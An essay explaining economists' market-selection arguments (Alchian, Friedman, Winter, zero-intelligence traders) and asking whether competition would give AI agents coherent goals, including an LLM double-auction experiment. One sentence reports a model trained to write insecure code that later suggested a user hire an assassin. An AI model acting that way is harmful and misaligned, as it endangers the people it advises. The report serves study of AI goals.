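# Market selection arguments that firms behave as if maximizing profit, applied to AI agents

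## What the argument about firms claims, and why it is applied to AI

The market selection hypothesis in economics is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, so economists can describe the survivors as maximizers. A firm that runs on habit or guesswork still counts as a maximizer if it does what a maximizer would have done, which economists call as-if maximization. The reasoning seems to carry over to AI systems because companies build, sell, copy and retire them. The question is whether commercial competition would produce agents with coherent goals, or only agents whose behavior is profitable in the conditions where someone tests it.

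### The textbook rule and the managers who ignored it

In the textbook account, a firm maximizes profit by increasing output until the next unit adds as much to its costs as to its revenue. Economists call these two amounts marginal cost and marginal revenue, and they call the theory built on them marginalism.

An imaginary workshop pays 1,000 dollars a week in rent, plus 60 in wood and wages for every chair. At a price of 100 it sells 40 chairs a week, and it sells one more for each dollar it cuts from the price and one fewer for each dollar it adds. To sell the 40th chair, the owner has to cut the price of every chair from 101 to 100, so that chair adds only 61 dollars to revenue. It costs 60, so it is just worth making. A 41st chair would add 59 and still cost 60. The owner therefore does best by making 40 chairs, for a profit of 600 a week. Rent doesn't affect this comparison. If the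 landlord raises it to 1,400, the best price is still 100, but profit falls to 200.

In 1939 two Oxford economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, reported that businessmen did not think this way. Their research group had sent businessmen questionnaires, then invited them to Oxford to discuss their answers. The sample of 38 firms was small and unrepresentative, but a high proportion of them set prices the same way. According to *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin, 1997), a company estimated its average cost, including overheads, at some "normal" level of output and added a percentage. Hall and Hitch called this full-cost pricing. They thought it could maximize profits only by accident, but they defended the managers, arguing that producers cannot know their demand or marginal revenue curves.

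The workshop illustrates the kind of accident they had in mind. Suppose its owner treats 40 chairs as normal output and adds 20% to full cost. At the old rent, full cost is 85 dollars a chair, the price is 102, and the workshop earns 596 a week, just below the maximum. At the new rent, full cost is 95 and the price is 114. Sales fall to 26 chairs and profit falls to 4 dollars, whereas a maximizer would have earned 200. Real managers were less rigid. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, notes that a few of Hall and Hitch's respondents admitted they might charge more when demand was exceptionally high, and that a larger number might charge less when it was exceptionally depressed.

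Richard Lester, a Princeton economist, made a second challenge in 1946, based on wages. A minimum wage had raised labor costs in the American South relative to the North around 1940, yet employment in some of the industries concerned had grown more in the South. Lester asked Southern companies how they reacted to higher relative costs. Their most common answer was making production more efficient, followed by using labor-saving equipment, selling harder, and changing prices or products. Cutting output and employment, the textbook response, ranked last. The most common answer also counted against profit maximization, because a firm that can find new efficiencies when wages rise could presumably have made more profit before.

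Fritz Machlup defended the standard theory later that year. He distrusted questionnaires in general, partly because businessmen and economists do not mean the same things by the same words. He also argued that the evidence counted against only the simplest model, in which a firm under perfect competition maximizes its short-run profit, and that almost any other marginalist model could accommodate it. His best-remembered point was an analogy with a driver overtaking a truck. A theorist modeling the maneuver needs the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the available acceleration, but the driver just "sizes up" the situation and goes. So the fact that managers never calculate a marginal cost does not refute marginalism.

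Two decades later Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, complained that readers had missed half of the analogy. In fog, the theorist can predict slower traffic and more accidents, but not that any particular driver will slow down. If only a few cars are on the road, even the prediction about traffic may fail. Similarly, an economist can predict how higher wages will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what a particular textile company will do. Predicting an industry's response is a much more modest claim than "firms maximize profit".

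By about 1955 most economists regarded the dispute as settled in marginalism's favor. Heflebower had shown that firms' margins moved roughly with demand over the business cycle, and the profession took this to mean that full-cost pricing was marginalism in different words. Mongin is unimpressed, with good reason. Joan Robinson's theory of monopoly already gave an exact condition for the profit-maximizing margin:

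(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

Here P is the price, MC is marginal cost, and e is the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by one percent. In the workshop, at a price of 100, both sides equal 0.4. Heflebower could have checked whether actual margins were close to the value this equation gives, but did not. Showing that margins respond to demand is weak evidence that they respond by the right amount.

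Managers, meanwhile, continued to set prices as they had before. Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu (2015), in *Average-cost pricing*, surveyed more than 14,000 firms in seven European countries. Among those that set their own prices as a margin over some measure of cost, about three quarters used total cost and a quarter used variable cost. The share using total cost hardly varied with firm size, but it ranged from 62% in the United Kingdom to 84% in Spain. The survey is good evidence of how managers describe their pricing, but it does not measure how much profit they give up. Some may give up none, since Altomonte and colleagues also show that pricing on total cost can be the best policy for a firm that has to keep its risk of bankruptcy below some limit.

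### Intention, adaptation and selection

Lester and Machlup were arguing largely about how managers think. Armen Alchian, who wrote an influential paper in response to them, later called both positions irrelevant, as Levallois (2008) recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*. To see why they might seem irrelevant, suppose the workshop does charge exactly 100. It could have arrived at that price in at least three ways.

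A workshop owner may charge the profit-maximizing price, say 100, for any of three reasons. The first is intention, where the owner worked out that price and aimed for it. The second is adaptation, where a firm changes through learning, imitation or choice. The owner may have tried several prices and kept the one that earned the most, or copied an apparently successful neighbor, without anyone knowing which price maximizes profit. The third is selection, where the population changes because some members grow, survive or are copied more than others. The owner may have picked 100 arbitrarily and never changed it, while workshops with worse prices closed or failed to grow. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) contrasts individuals adapting to their environment with an environment "adopting" them, and Milton Friedman used a similar idea in 1953 to defend the assumption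 that firms maximize profit.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, add a possibility in which no firm maximizes profit. Firms' errors may cancel out in total supply and demand, so that market prices and quantities are the same as if every firm did maximize profit.

While conditions stay the same, an outsider who sees the price of 100 cannot tell these histories apart, but a change in conditions can reveal the difference. Suppose the wood for each chair costs 10 dollars more, which raises the best price to 105. An owner who understands the problem can charge 105 that week, while one who learns by trial may take a year to find that price, or may settle on 103. Under pure selection, every owner keeps their old price, and the average price in the trade changes only as some workshops shrink and others expand. The trade will not arrive at 105 if nobody was already charging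 it.

### What selection needs

Biologists have a standard list of what a population needs before selection can change it over time. The best-known version comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, extracted three principles from Darwin:

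1. Individuals in the population differ (variation).
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter (heredity).

Lewontin saw the scheme as applying at every level of biological organization. Its logic doesn't require genes, so economists can ask whether firms meet the same conditions.

Suppose a hundred workshops like the one above all pay the higher rent. Fifty of them charge 100 and earn 200 a week, while the other fifty use the full-cost formula, charge 114 and earn 4. Each group follows a decision rule, a stable mapping from what a firm observes to what it does. The more profitable workshops put their profits into new branches, opening one a year for every five workshops they have, and each branch keeps its parent's rule. The others cannot afford to open any. Assume the branches open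 in new towns and do not drive down anyone's prices. After ten years, about 310 workshops charge 100 and fifty charge 114, so the share using the more profitable rule has risen from 50% to 86%. The rule spread because the workshops using it grew and their branches copied it, without any owner comparing the two rules or any workshop going bankrupt.

The result disappears if any of the conditions is missing. If all hundred workshops had charged 114, there would have been no better rule to spread. If both rules had earned the same, neither group would have grown faster than the other. Heredity is the easiest condition to overlook. If the manager of each new branch had chosen between the two rules by tossing a coin, the profitable workshops would still have paid for every new branch, but about half of those branches would have charged 114, and the trade would have stayed roughly evenly split.

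### From firms to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by choosing and taking actions. A system that takes an instruction, makes a plan, operates software and deals with problems fits this definition much better than a chatbot that answers one question. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of telling a system to make $1 million on an online retail platform, starting with $100,000, and leaving it to work out how.

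Developers usually build such agents on large language models, which they first train to predict text and then train further, for instance by rewarding outputs that human evaluators would score highly or actions that complete a task. Hadfield and Koh write that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", even though this training seems likely to produce a maximizer. Developers specify rewards incompletely, much as people write incomplete contracts, and the trained network contains no readable statement of its aims. Market competition then shapes which agents developers design and customers deploy, and Hadfield and Koh list its effect among the questions economists should study.

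One would like to know whether an agent has goal coherence, meaning stable aims that fit together and guide its action across different situations, including new ones. For example, two agents might buy supplies for a company, one aiming to keep the company's total costs down and the other simply picking the lowest list price. They will choose the same supplier in a test where every list price is the full price, but different suppliers when the one with the lowest list price has hidden delivery charges that make it more expensive overall.

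The evidence on real systems is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose consistently enough to fit expected utility maximization, the standard economic model of a rational chooser. They also cite work that casts doubt on whether these models have stable preferences. In one case, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and it later suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. These results all concern models from 2025 or earlier, and they provide little evidence about what a longer period of commercial competition would do.

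The selection argument is interesting for AI because, if competition alone produces coherent goals, AI agents could acquire them without reflecting on their own preferences and without any developer intending it. But competition might produce only behavior that succeeds under the conditions in which it was tested. In that case, a long record of commercial success would be a poor guide to what an agent does next.

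It is easy to slide between three different claims in this area:

- The population shows a regularity. Prices, quantities or typical behavior respond to a change roughly as they would if every member maximized.
- Each survivor behaves consistently in the conditions where it has faced a test.
- Each survivor contains a stable goal that would guide it in new conditions.

The workshop with the full-cost formula shows that behavior can be consistent without a stable goal behind it. The workshop only followed a formula that happened to suit the old rent, and at that rent it earned more than 99% of the maximum profit week after week. An accountant could have reviewed years of its books and concluded that it was a near-perfect maximizer. When the rent next rose, the workshop lost almost all of its profit.

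A pattern that holds for a population need not hold for each of its members. Blume and Easley distinguish whether markets select for profit maximizers from whether the economy as a whole behaves as if only maximizers existed. The pattern was enough for Machlup, who treated the firm as "only a theoretical link" between a change in conditions and a change in prices, and did not mind if no real company resembled it. But someone about to give an AI agent access to a company's bank account needs to know what that particular agent will do in situations nobody has tested.

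## How competition could produce maximizing behavior that nobody intends

Alchian starts from the problem that "maximize profit" is not a usable guide to action when the future is uncertain, which both sides of the marginalist dispute had neglected. He had met this problem in practice. Levallois recounts that Alchian spent the late 1940s consulting for RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and tested the formulas that manufacturers used to predict how much labor an airplane would take. For a run of 1,000 airplanes, the predictions were off by 25% on average, so a plan that looked slightly better on paper could easily turn out worse.

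Suppose the workshop owner can take one of two contracts. Dining chairs will earn either $150 or $250, and wardrobes will either earn $800 or lose $300, with equal chances in each case. Wardrobes have the higher expected profit (the average of the possible profits, weighted by probability), at $250 against $200 for chairs. But the owner will receive one of the possible profits, not the average. If the worst result from wardrobes beat the best result from chairs, the instruction "maximize profit" would settle the choice. Because the two ranges overlap, the owner has to decide how much risk to accept, which the instruction doesn't specify.

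Alchian argued that maximizing expected profit doesn't solve the owner's problem, because it ignores the spread of possible outcomes, which is what made the choice difficult. He took the core of this argument from the economist Gerhard Tintner, and he thought economists were still looking for a satisfactory way to choose between distributions of outcomes.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian therefore focused on which firms survive rather than how they make decisions. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, much as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody runs their hardest.

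This is a far weaker requirement than maximization. If the workshop charges a price p, its weekly profit is

profit = 1,600 − (p − 100)² − rent

At the original rent of 1,000 dollars, the business makes a profit at any whole-dollar price from 76 to 124. One of those 49 prices maximizes profit, but an owner who charges 80 dollars still makes 200 dollars a week and can stay open indefinitely.

To see how much economics could do without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveler planned anything. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no traveler has changed course. Anyone who met the successful travelers might mistake their luck for wisdom.

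Selection works easily in the story because someone is already on the right road and everyone stays on the road they picked. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained what would keep a real firm on the same course. Alchian also lets stranded travelers start driving again when gasoline reaches their road, whereas bankrupt firms rarely get to resume business.

Some companies last a century, and Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to show that luck could explain even that. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has fallen back to a tie. After ten years, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

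The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is roughly √(2/(πN)). This gives closer to 80 pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Playing a hundred times as long cuts the number of surviving pairs only by a factor of ten. In the pairs that last ten years, the leader is ahead by about 13,000 tosses on average, which would look like great skill. So a company's age is not evidence of foresight unless we know how many companies started out with it and how large, risky and frequent their bets were.

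Alchian's most useful example concerns wages, the subject of Lester's survey. Suppose every manager in an industry says, truthfully, that higher wages have no effect on how many workers they employ. Firms that use less labor per unit of capital will still have lower costs than the others after a wage increase, and more of them will survive. Say fifty workshops each use ten workers and one machine, and another fifty each use six workers and three machines, so the industry has four workers per machine. Wages rise, and thirty of the ten-worker workshops close. The industry now has about 2.9 workers per machine, though no surviving workshop has hired or fired anyone.

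If that is right, a questionnaire cannot refute the prediction that higher wages make an industry use less labor relative to capital. But the example supports only a prediction about the direction of the change. The ratio of 2.9 need not be the most profitable one, because it depends on which kinds of workshop happened to exist and how many of them closed.

### Imitation, and a grasshopper on the rocks

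Alchian then added purpose to the model, since he did not believe that managers really act at random. Managers who cannot calculate the best action can still see which firms are doing well and copy what those firms have in common. He suggests that conventional markups began this way, which would mean that the full-cost formula reflects what once worked for some firm. Copying also produces new practices, because some firms copy badly and happen to find an improvement. In his biological analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

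Alchian expected much less from trial and error. A firm that makes small changes and keeps the ones that raise profit will reach the best position only if it can tell whether each trial succeeded, and only if profit rises all the way there. He pictures a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to climb down first, or hop. The workshop's profit has a single peak, so small price changes would work. But suppose it could earn much more by selling a few luxury chairs at 400 dollars. Small increases from 100 would not take it there, because profit would fall before it rose. And if wood prices and fashions are also changing, the owner can't tell whether the new price caused a good month.

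How common a practice becomes therefore depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely it is to survive once they do. Even an excellent practice won't spread if no firm tries it. For this reason, Alchian warned that an economist may be "pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' responses will converge on what they would have chosen with perfect foresight.

### Enke adds intense competition

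Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to write his argument down, made a bolder claim a year later. In *On maximizing profits*, Enke (1951) argued that if firms actively compete, rather than each holding an isolated monopoly, only those very close to their best position will survive in the long run, whether they got there by luck or skill. He concluded that economists can then make predictions about the whole industry "as if each and every firm" had worked out how to earn the most it could in the long run (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*).

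Suppose the workshop's profits attract newcomers, who bid up the rent for suitable premises. At a rent of 1,400 dollars a week, only prices from 86 to 114 still cover costs. At 1,590 the range is 97 to 103, and at 1,600 a workshop breaks even only if it charges exactly 100. Competition has then made Alchian's loose requirement so strict that a workshop must charge the profit-maximizing price to survive, whether or not its owner understands why.

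But the rent gets that high only because some workshop charges 100. If every workshop charged 114, the bidding would stop at 1,404. They would all break even in a competitive trade, even though each could have made 196 dollars a week more by charging a different price. Low profits are a sign of competition, but they don't show that anyone is maximizing.

Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, deals with this problem by letting new firms keep arriving. In Luo's model, one firm enters each period, whether or not there is any profit to make. It draws its output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated losses exceed its accumulated profits. If each firm is tiny relative to the market, entry costs are small enough and enough time passes, the survivors are very likely to be firms that happened to draw almost exactly the profit-maximizing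 output. They also have the most efficient technology and the best market conditions, so a firm that draws the right output but has poor technology still fails.

So Enke's conclusion can be made rigorous under two assumptions. In every period, there must be some chance that a newcomer gets everything right. The best choice must also stay the same over time. In Luo's model, the output at which a given firm earns the most per unit doesn't change as rivals come and go, just as the workshop's best price stays at 100 as the rent rises. Alchian, however, was concerned with a world in which the best choice changes.

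The economist Edith Penrose criticized the approach at the time. In Gojon's (2023) account, she asked how economists could know which firms would survive without knowing how to make a profit. Alchian replied that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. That seems right, since one can know that low-cost firms will do better after a wage increase without knowing how to run one. Penrose's other objection is harder to answer. She argued that survival gives the same results as profit maximization only under intense competition, which the theory brought in as a deus ex machina. How intense competition is, and how long it stays that way, has to be measured in each trade.

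### Friedman defends the maximization hypothesis itself

Milton Friedman used the selection argument to defend the textbook hypothesis as it stood. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that one should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how accurately its assumptions describe the world. He thought that asking businessmen how they make decisions was a poor test of economics, like asking octogenarians for the secret of their long lives.

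Milton Friedman argues that one can predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf knows the relevant physics and seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given its neighbors. Leaves know nothing, but they grow where there is sun, so the result is the same. His second example is an expert billiards player, whose shots one could predict by supposing that the player works out the angles with complicated formulas. The player doesn't do this, but someone who could not achieve much the same result would not be an expert.

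Friedman thinks it is "only a short step" from here to firms. He says that under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue in everything they do.

The step needs more justification than Friedman suggests, because the two examples support different expectations about new situations. An expert billiards player has practiced on thousands of arrangements of the balls and will probably do well on a new one. Leaves respond to light through a fixed process, and Friedman says that the sunlight hypothesis holds only for some class of circumstances, which he doesn't know how to define. A surviving firm could resemble either one. The owner who understands the chair market is like the billiards player, and the owner who happened to pick 100 is more like the leaf.

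On page 22 of the essay, Friedman argues that natural selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis that firms maximize returns. He allows that the immediate cause of a firm's behavior could be anything, including habit or chance. If the behavior is consistent with maximizing returns, the firm prospers and gains resources to expand. Otherwise, it tends to lose resources and can survive only with outside help.

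Taken literally, Friedman's claim is false of the workshop at its original rent. An owner who charges 102 isn't maximizing profit, but still makes 596 dollars a week and needs no outside help. The claim holds only if competition is as intense as Enke assumes, or if it means just that the owner at 102 loses ground to faster-growing rivals. Blume and Easley also cite the economist Tjalling Koopmans's complaint that if selection is the reason to believe in maximization, economists should build their theories on selection directly.

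### Where Alchian and Friedman part

The two arguments make different claims, but people often conflate them, partly because they were closely related from the start. Friedman refereed Alchian's paper and said that his own leaf example was similar in spirit but developed independently.

The main difference is that Friedman's hypothesis is about individual firms. In the wage example, it implies that a typical workshop will cut back on labor, as a maximizer would. Alchian's prediction would come true even if no workshop changed anything, because the labor-heavy ones would close more often. He states in a footnote that economists don't even have to suppose that each firm acts *as if* it had their diagrams, just as physicists don't have to suppose that atoms know the laws of nature.

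Alchian and Friedman also treated uncertainty differently. Alchian gave up "profit maximization" as a description of what firms do because firms face uncertainty. Friedman agreed in a footnote that nobody can deliberately maximize profits in advance, but he substituted "expected returns" and set the remaining issues aside as not basic to his argument. Alchian's theory relies entirely on selection and imitation, whereas Friedman thought there was stronger evidence than selection in the countless occasions on which economists had used the hypothesis without its predictions failing, though he conceded that this evidence was extremely hard to document.

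Levallois sees less difference between them. On his reading, Alchian borrowed the logic of statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives steady properties like temperature from the disorderly motion of molecules, and expected the population of firms to converge on maximizers. Alchian does make the physics analogy explicitly, but he questions this convergence in the closing pages of his paper, and his survival test doesn't require it.

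The difference matters when people use Alchian to defend existing institutions. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, suggest that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as excessive bureaucracy, may help them, and that the persistence of these defects is strong evidence that they do. By Alchian's own test, persistence shows only that the firms did better than the rivals they actually had. The bureaucracy might have helped them or been a handicap that their rivals shared.

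### Limits that do the work without selection

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the Chicago economist Gary Becker proposed another way that markets could be orderly even when the people in them behave irrationally. His explanation requires only a limit on what people can afford, and doesn't depend on firms failing or copying each other.

Suppose each household has 120 dollars a week to spend on bread and cheese, which both cost 2 dollars a piece. If each household picks at random among the combinations that use up its money, the average household buys 30 of each. If the price of bread then doubles to 4 dollars, nobody can afford more than 30 loaves, and the average falls to 15. Part of that fall occurs because the households are poorer. But even if each household gets 180 dollars, enough to buy the old average basket at the new prices, the average is still only 22.5 loaves,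 along with 45 pieces of cheese. An economist looking at the totals would see people sensibly switching from bread to cheese, although none of these households prefers one to the other. A particular household may well buy more bread than before.

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder applied this idea in 1993 to a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Stock exchanges work on the same principle. Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that people trading this way in a laboratory, each knowing only their own price limit, quickly approach the price at which supply equals demand.

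Suppose that in a market like Smith's, eleven buyers value an item at $0.75, $1.00 and so on up to $3.25, and eleven sellers have costs of the same eleven amounts. Each can trade one item. The largest possible total gain is $7.50, which comes from matching the six highest-valuing buyers with the six lowest-cost sellers. The market's allocative efficiency is the share of this maximum that traders achieve. Prices don't directly affect this share, because a price only divides the gain between buyer and seller.

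If all 22 traders bid at random until everybody has traded, the total gain is zero, because the buyers' values and the sellers' costs add up to the same amount. If buyers cannot bid above their value and sellers cannot ask below their cost, no trade can reduce the total gain, and the buyers who value the item most can outbid the others. Mistakes still happen, but many reduce the total gain only slightly. If the buyer who values the item at $1.75 gets it instead of the buyer who values it at $2.25, and nothing else goes wrong, efficiency is still 93%.

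Gode and Sunder simulated auctions with programs they called "zero-intelligence" traders. When the programs could trade at a loss, they did not achieve efficient outcomes. When a rule prevented them from doing so, efficiency came close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency depends largely on the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

*Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, argues that this conclusion attributes too much to the auction. An exchange can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but not from bidding more than an item is worth to them, because it has no information about that value. The refusal to trade at a loss is therefore a form of rationality that Gode and Sunder built into the traders. Bankruptcy can eventually impose something similar on real firms, but only after they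 have lost money, whereas the programs obeyed the rule on every bid.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices in these simulations converge. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the random traders and 1.70 for people in the same kind of market. It was 1.74 for programs that used past offers to estimate their chances of a deal, so a little learning was enough to reduce the variation to about the human level.

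The result also depends on the details of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results and finds that they depend crucially on an unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes their assumption that traders can draw fresh random prices, and finds that the no-loss rule alone then no longer secures an efficient result. The random traders had done well partly because they had so many chances to draw a price. Without fresh draws, learning improves efficiency sharply, whereas with them it slightly reduces efficiency.

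### Language models in the same market

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (September 2026, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*) put AI agents into the market described above, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers and limits from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply equals demand at $2.00 and six trades. All traders in a given market ran on the same language model. Each had instructions to maximize its own profit and never trade at a loss, though the software allowed losing trades. Each market lasted five rounds of up to 300 turns, and on each turn one randomly chosen agent could make an offer. The researchers ran ten markets for each of three models and compared the results with those of Smith's human traders.

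| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 to round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% to 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 67% |

Price dispersion here is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Only the smallest model improved steadily, as people do, and no model reached full efficiency in any round.

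The agents' haggling explains much of this. Most of their improved offers were better than the previous one by a single cent. GPT-5.4 agents usually refused to close a deal until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost vanished, and many rounds ended before that happened. In one round their average efficiency was 36%. Yet when the other side of the market had made the first offer, nearly all of the same agents opened at their own limit, offering to trade for no profit. It is hard to explain both habits as a single coherent policy of profit maximization.

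There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The slow hagglers might have completed more trades with more turns per round. The human comparison comes from one series of five rounds and has no efficiency figure, and newer models may trade differently. The experiment also doesn't test selection, since no agent went bankrupt or copied the successful ones. It is relevant to the Becker and Gode–Sunder route, in which order is supposed to come from the limits and the rules of the market.

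Gode and Sunder's programs had no aims but produced an almost efficient market, while the language models, which were explicitly told to make money, left between 9% and a third of the possible gains unclaimed in their final round. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the turn limits differ, but random bids will sometimes close a wide gap between buyer and seller by accident, which traders holding out for one more cent won't do. A good collective result is therefore poor evidence that the members are pursuing profit well, and a bad result doesn't show that they aren't trying.

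Like Machlup, Alchian made predictions about industries, not particular firms. A worker at one workshop still cannot tell whether the owner will buy a machine after the next wage increase or carry on as before until the money runs out.

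## What firms must keep and copy for selection to work

Friedman assumes that a firm that prospers this year will behave the same way next year. Sidney Winter, who had questioned the same assumption in Alchian's argument, thought much depended on it. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Winter built simple models of an industry to find out when competition would leave only profit maximizers.

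Winter separated a firm's actions from the rule that produces them. A firm that always sets its price 20% above its average cost changes the price whenever that cost changes, but it keeps the same rule. This year's profit depends on the firm's action, while the firm carries the rule into next year. So competition can favor one rule over another only when the two lead to different actions. Tokumaru similarly points out in *Innovation and Organization* that an outside observer who sees a firm repeat an action can't tell which circumstance triggers it.

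### Two pricing rules that earn the same profit

Imagine a trade in which every lamp costs 20 dollars to make. Firms using rule A add 25% to this unit cost. Firms using rule B estimate how buyers respond to price and compute the most profitable price. Rearranging Robinson's condition for the best margin gives

P = MC × e / (e − 1)

With an elasticity of 5, the best price is 20 × 5/4, or 25 dollars, which is the price rule A gives. A firm that sells 100 lamps a week at that price makes 500 dollars before rent, whichever rule it follows.

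Then buyers become less sensitive to price, and the elasticity falls to 3. The best price is now 20 × 3/2, or 30 dollars, which is 50% above cost. Firms using rule A still charge 25 dollars. Say they still sell 100 lamps each and make 500 dollars. If the elasticity is 3 at every price, a firm charging 30 dollars sells 100 × (25/30)³ lamps, or about 58, and makes 579 dollars. Firms using rule A now earn about 86% as much as firms using rule B.

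The first environment could have lasted a century without raising the share of firms using rule B. Winter used the term "selection equilibrium" for a state in which every firm breaks even, so none grows or shrinks. Tokumaru reproduces Winter's diagram of such an equilibrium in which three rules survive. Only one is the profit-maximizing rule, but the other two happen to give the right answer at the equilibrium price.

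A third kind of lamp maker shows that which rules selection removes depends on which conditions have varied. Firms using rule C always charge 25 dollars, and they also do perfectly well at first. If the cost of a lamp rises to 24 dollars while the elasticity is still 5, the best price becomes 30 dollars. Firms using rules A and B both charge that price and earn 241 dollars, while firms using rule C earn only 100. Years of fluctuating costs would drive out the rule C firms but leave the ratio of rule A firms to rule B firms unchanged.

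An economist might test for profit maximization by checking how prices respond to costs, and every firm using rule A would pass. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, complains that economists routinely count such results as successes for the standard theory, although the evolutionary theory predicts them too. He compares this to an economist inviting a skeptic to look for hundred-dollar bills on the sidewalk, when both already expect to find none. This weakens Friedman's appeal to all the occasions on which the maximization hypothesis had not failed, because we would need to know how many of them could have exposed a firm using rule A.

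Selection could also work against the maximizers. If rule B requires 10 dollars a week of market research, a firm using it earns 490 dollars a week in the first environment, while a firm using rule A earns 500. If that environment lasted for enough years, competition would remove the firms using rule B, the only ones that could have coped with the change.

### The conditions that Friedman left out

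Five conditions emerge from Winter's critique:

1. Some firm already behaves in the profit-maximizing way.
2. It does so because of a rule that it keeps, and not through a lucky act.
3. Profitable firms expand.
4. Conditions stay the same for long enough.
5. New firms do not keep bringing poor rules back.

Selection needs a maximizer to be present. This is easy to miss because a trade without one can look just as competitive, as the workshops that all charged 114 dollars did. Winter included the maximizing rule among the rules in his model industry from the start. Friedman's argument also needs that rule to be present, but he doesn't say where it comes from.

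If firms choose afresh after a lucky year, that year has no lasting effect on their trade. The chair trade, for example, stayed evenly split because the branch managers tossed coins. Winter wrote in 1975 that if nothing links one generation's characteristics to the next's, there "could be no natural selection and no evolution."

Lasting luck can harm selection more than a single lucky year. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and chance. Chance events are occasionally extreme, and their effects carry over from one period to the next. Over time, outstanding results become more likely to reflect luck than skill, and selection can end up working against the most skilled firms. For example, a lamp maker whose shop happens to be next to a new railway station will prosper with almost any pricing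 rule, and will use the same rule in its next ten shops.

Friedman came closest to stating the condition about growth when he wrote that successful firms acquire resources with which to expand, but they must also use those resources to expand. In Winter's model, firms with positive profits reinvest and grow, firms with losses shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. If the owners using rule B take their extra 79 dollars a week home, their firms will be no larger in ten years than those using rule A. Winter also noted that successful firms may push up the prices of their inputs as they expand, and may then no longer be the most profitable. He and Richard Nelson later stressed that profitability rankings shift with market conditions. Blume and Easley show that growth out of retained earnings can leave only profit-maximizing firms without bringing the market to its competitive equilibrium.

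Selection among the lamp makers could be extremely slow. Suppose each firm's growth is proportional to its profit before rent, so that firms using rule B grow by 10% a year and firms using rule A by 8.6%. Starting from equal shares, the firms using rule B would have 60% of the trade after 33 years and 90% after 177. Rent makes selection much faster. If premises cost 500 dollars a week, firms using rule A only break even and stop growing, while firms using rule B still grow by 10% a year and reach 90% in 23 years. The effect of the same 14% shortfall in profit can therefore be large or very small, depending on how much of it competition allows a firm to absorb.

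Winter's fourth condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. He argued that non-maximizing firms which had survived in equilibrium might disappear if conditions changed radically and the new conditions lasted long enough. So the industry needs a change large enough to make some decision rules perform worse than others, followed by perhaps decades of stability. Winter doubted that we can count on both. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reviews work that gives his doubts some support. Carroll and Harrison (1994) set the parameters of models of competition among organizations to reflect a large body of empirical research, and found that the populations took a very long time to settle. Weaker strategies often survived because they had become established early.

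Frequent disturbances can even put maximizers at a disadvantage. Tokumaru reports a simulation by Ulrich Witt (1986) in which profit maximizers were the most profitable firms but less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers had built almost exactly the right capacity for the demand they expected, which left them no margin when demand changed.

New firms can undo what selection achieves. Suppose that 20% of the firms using rule A close each year, against 10% of those using rule B, and that a new firm replaces each one that closes. If nine in ten new firms use rule A, perhaps because their accountants recommend it, the share of firms using rule A settles at 82%, even though they fail twice as often as the others.

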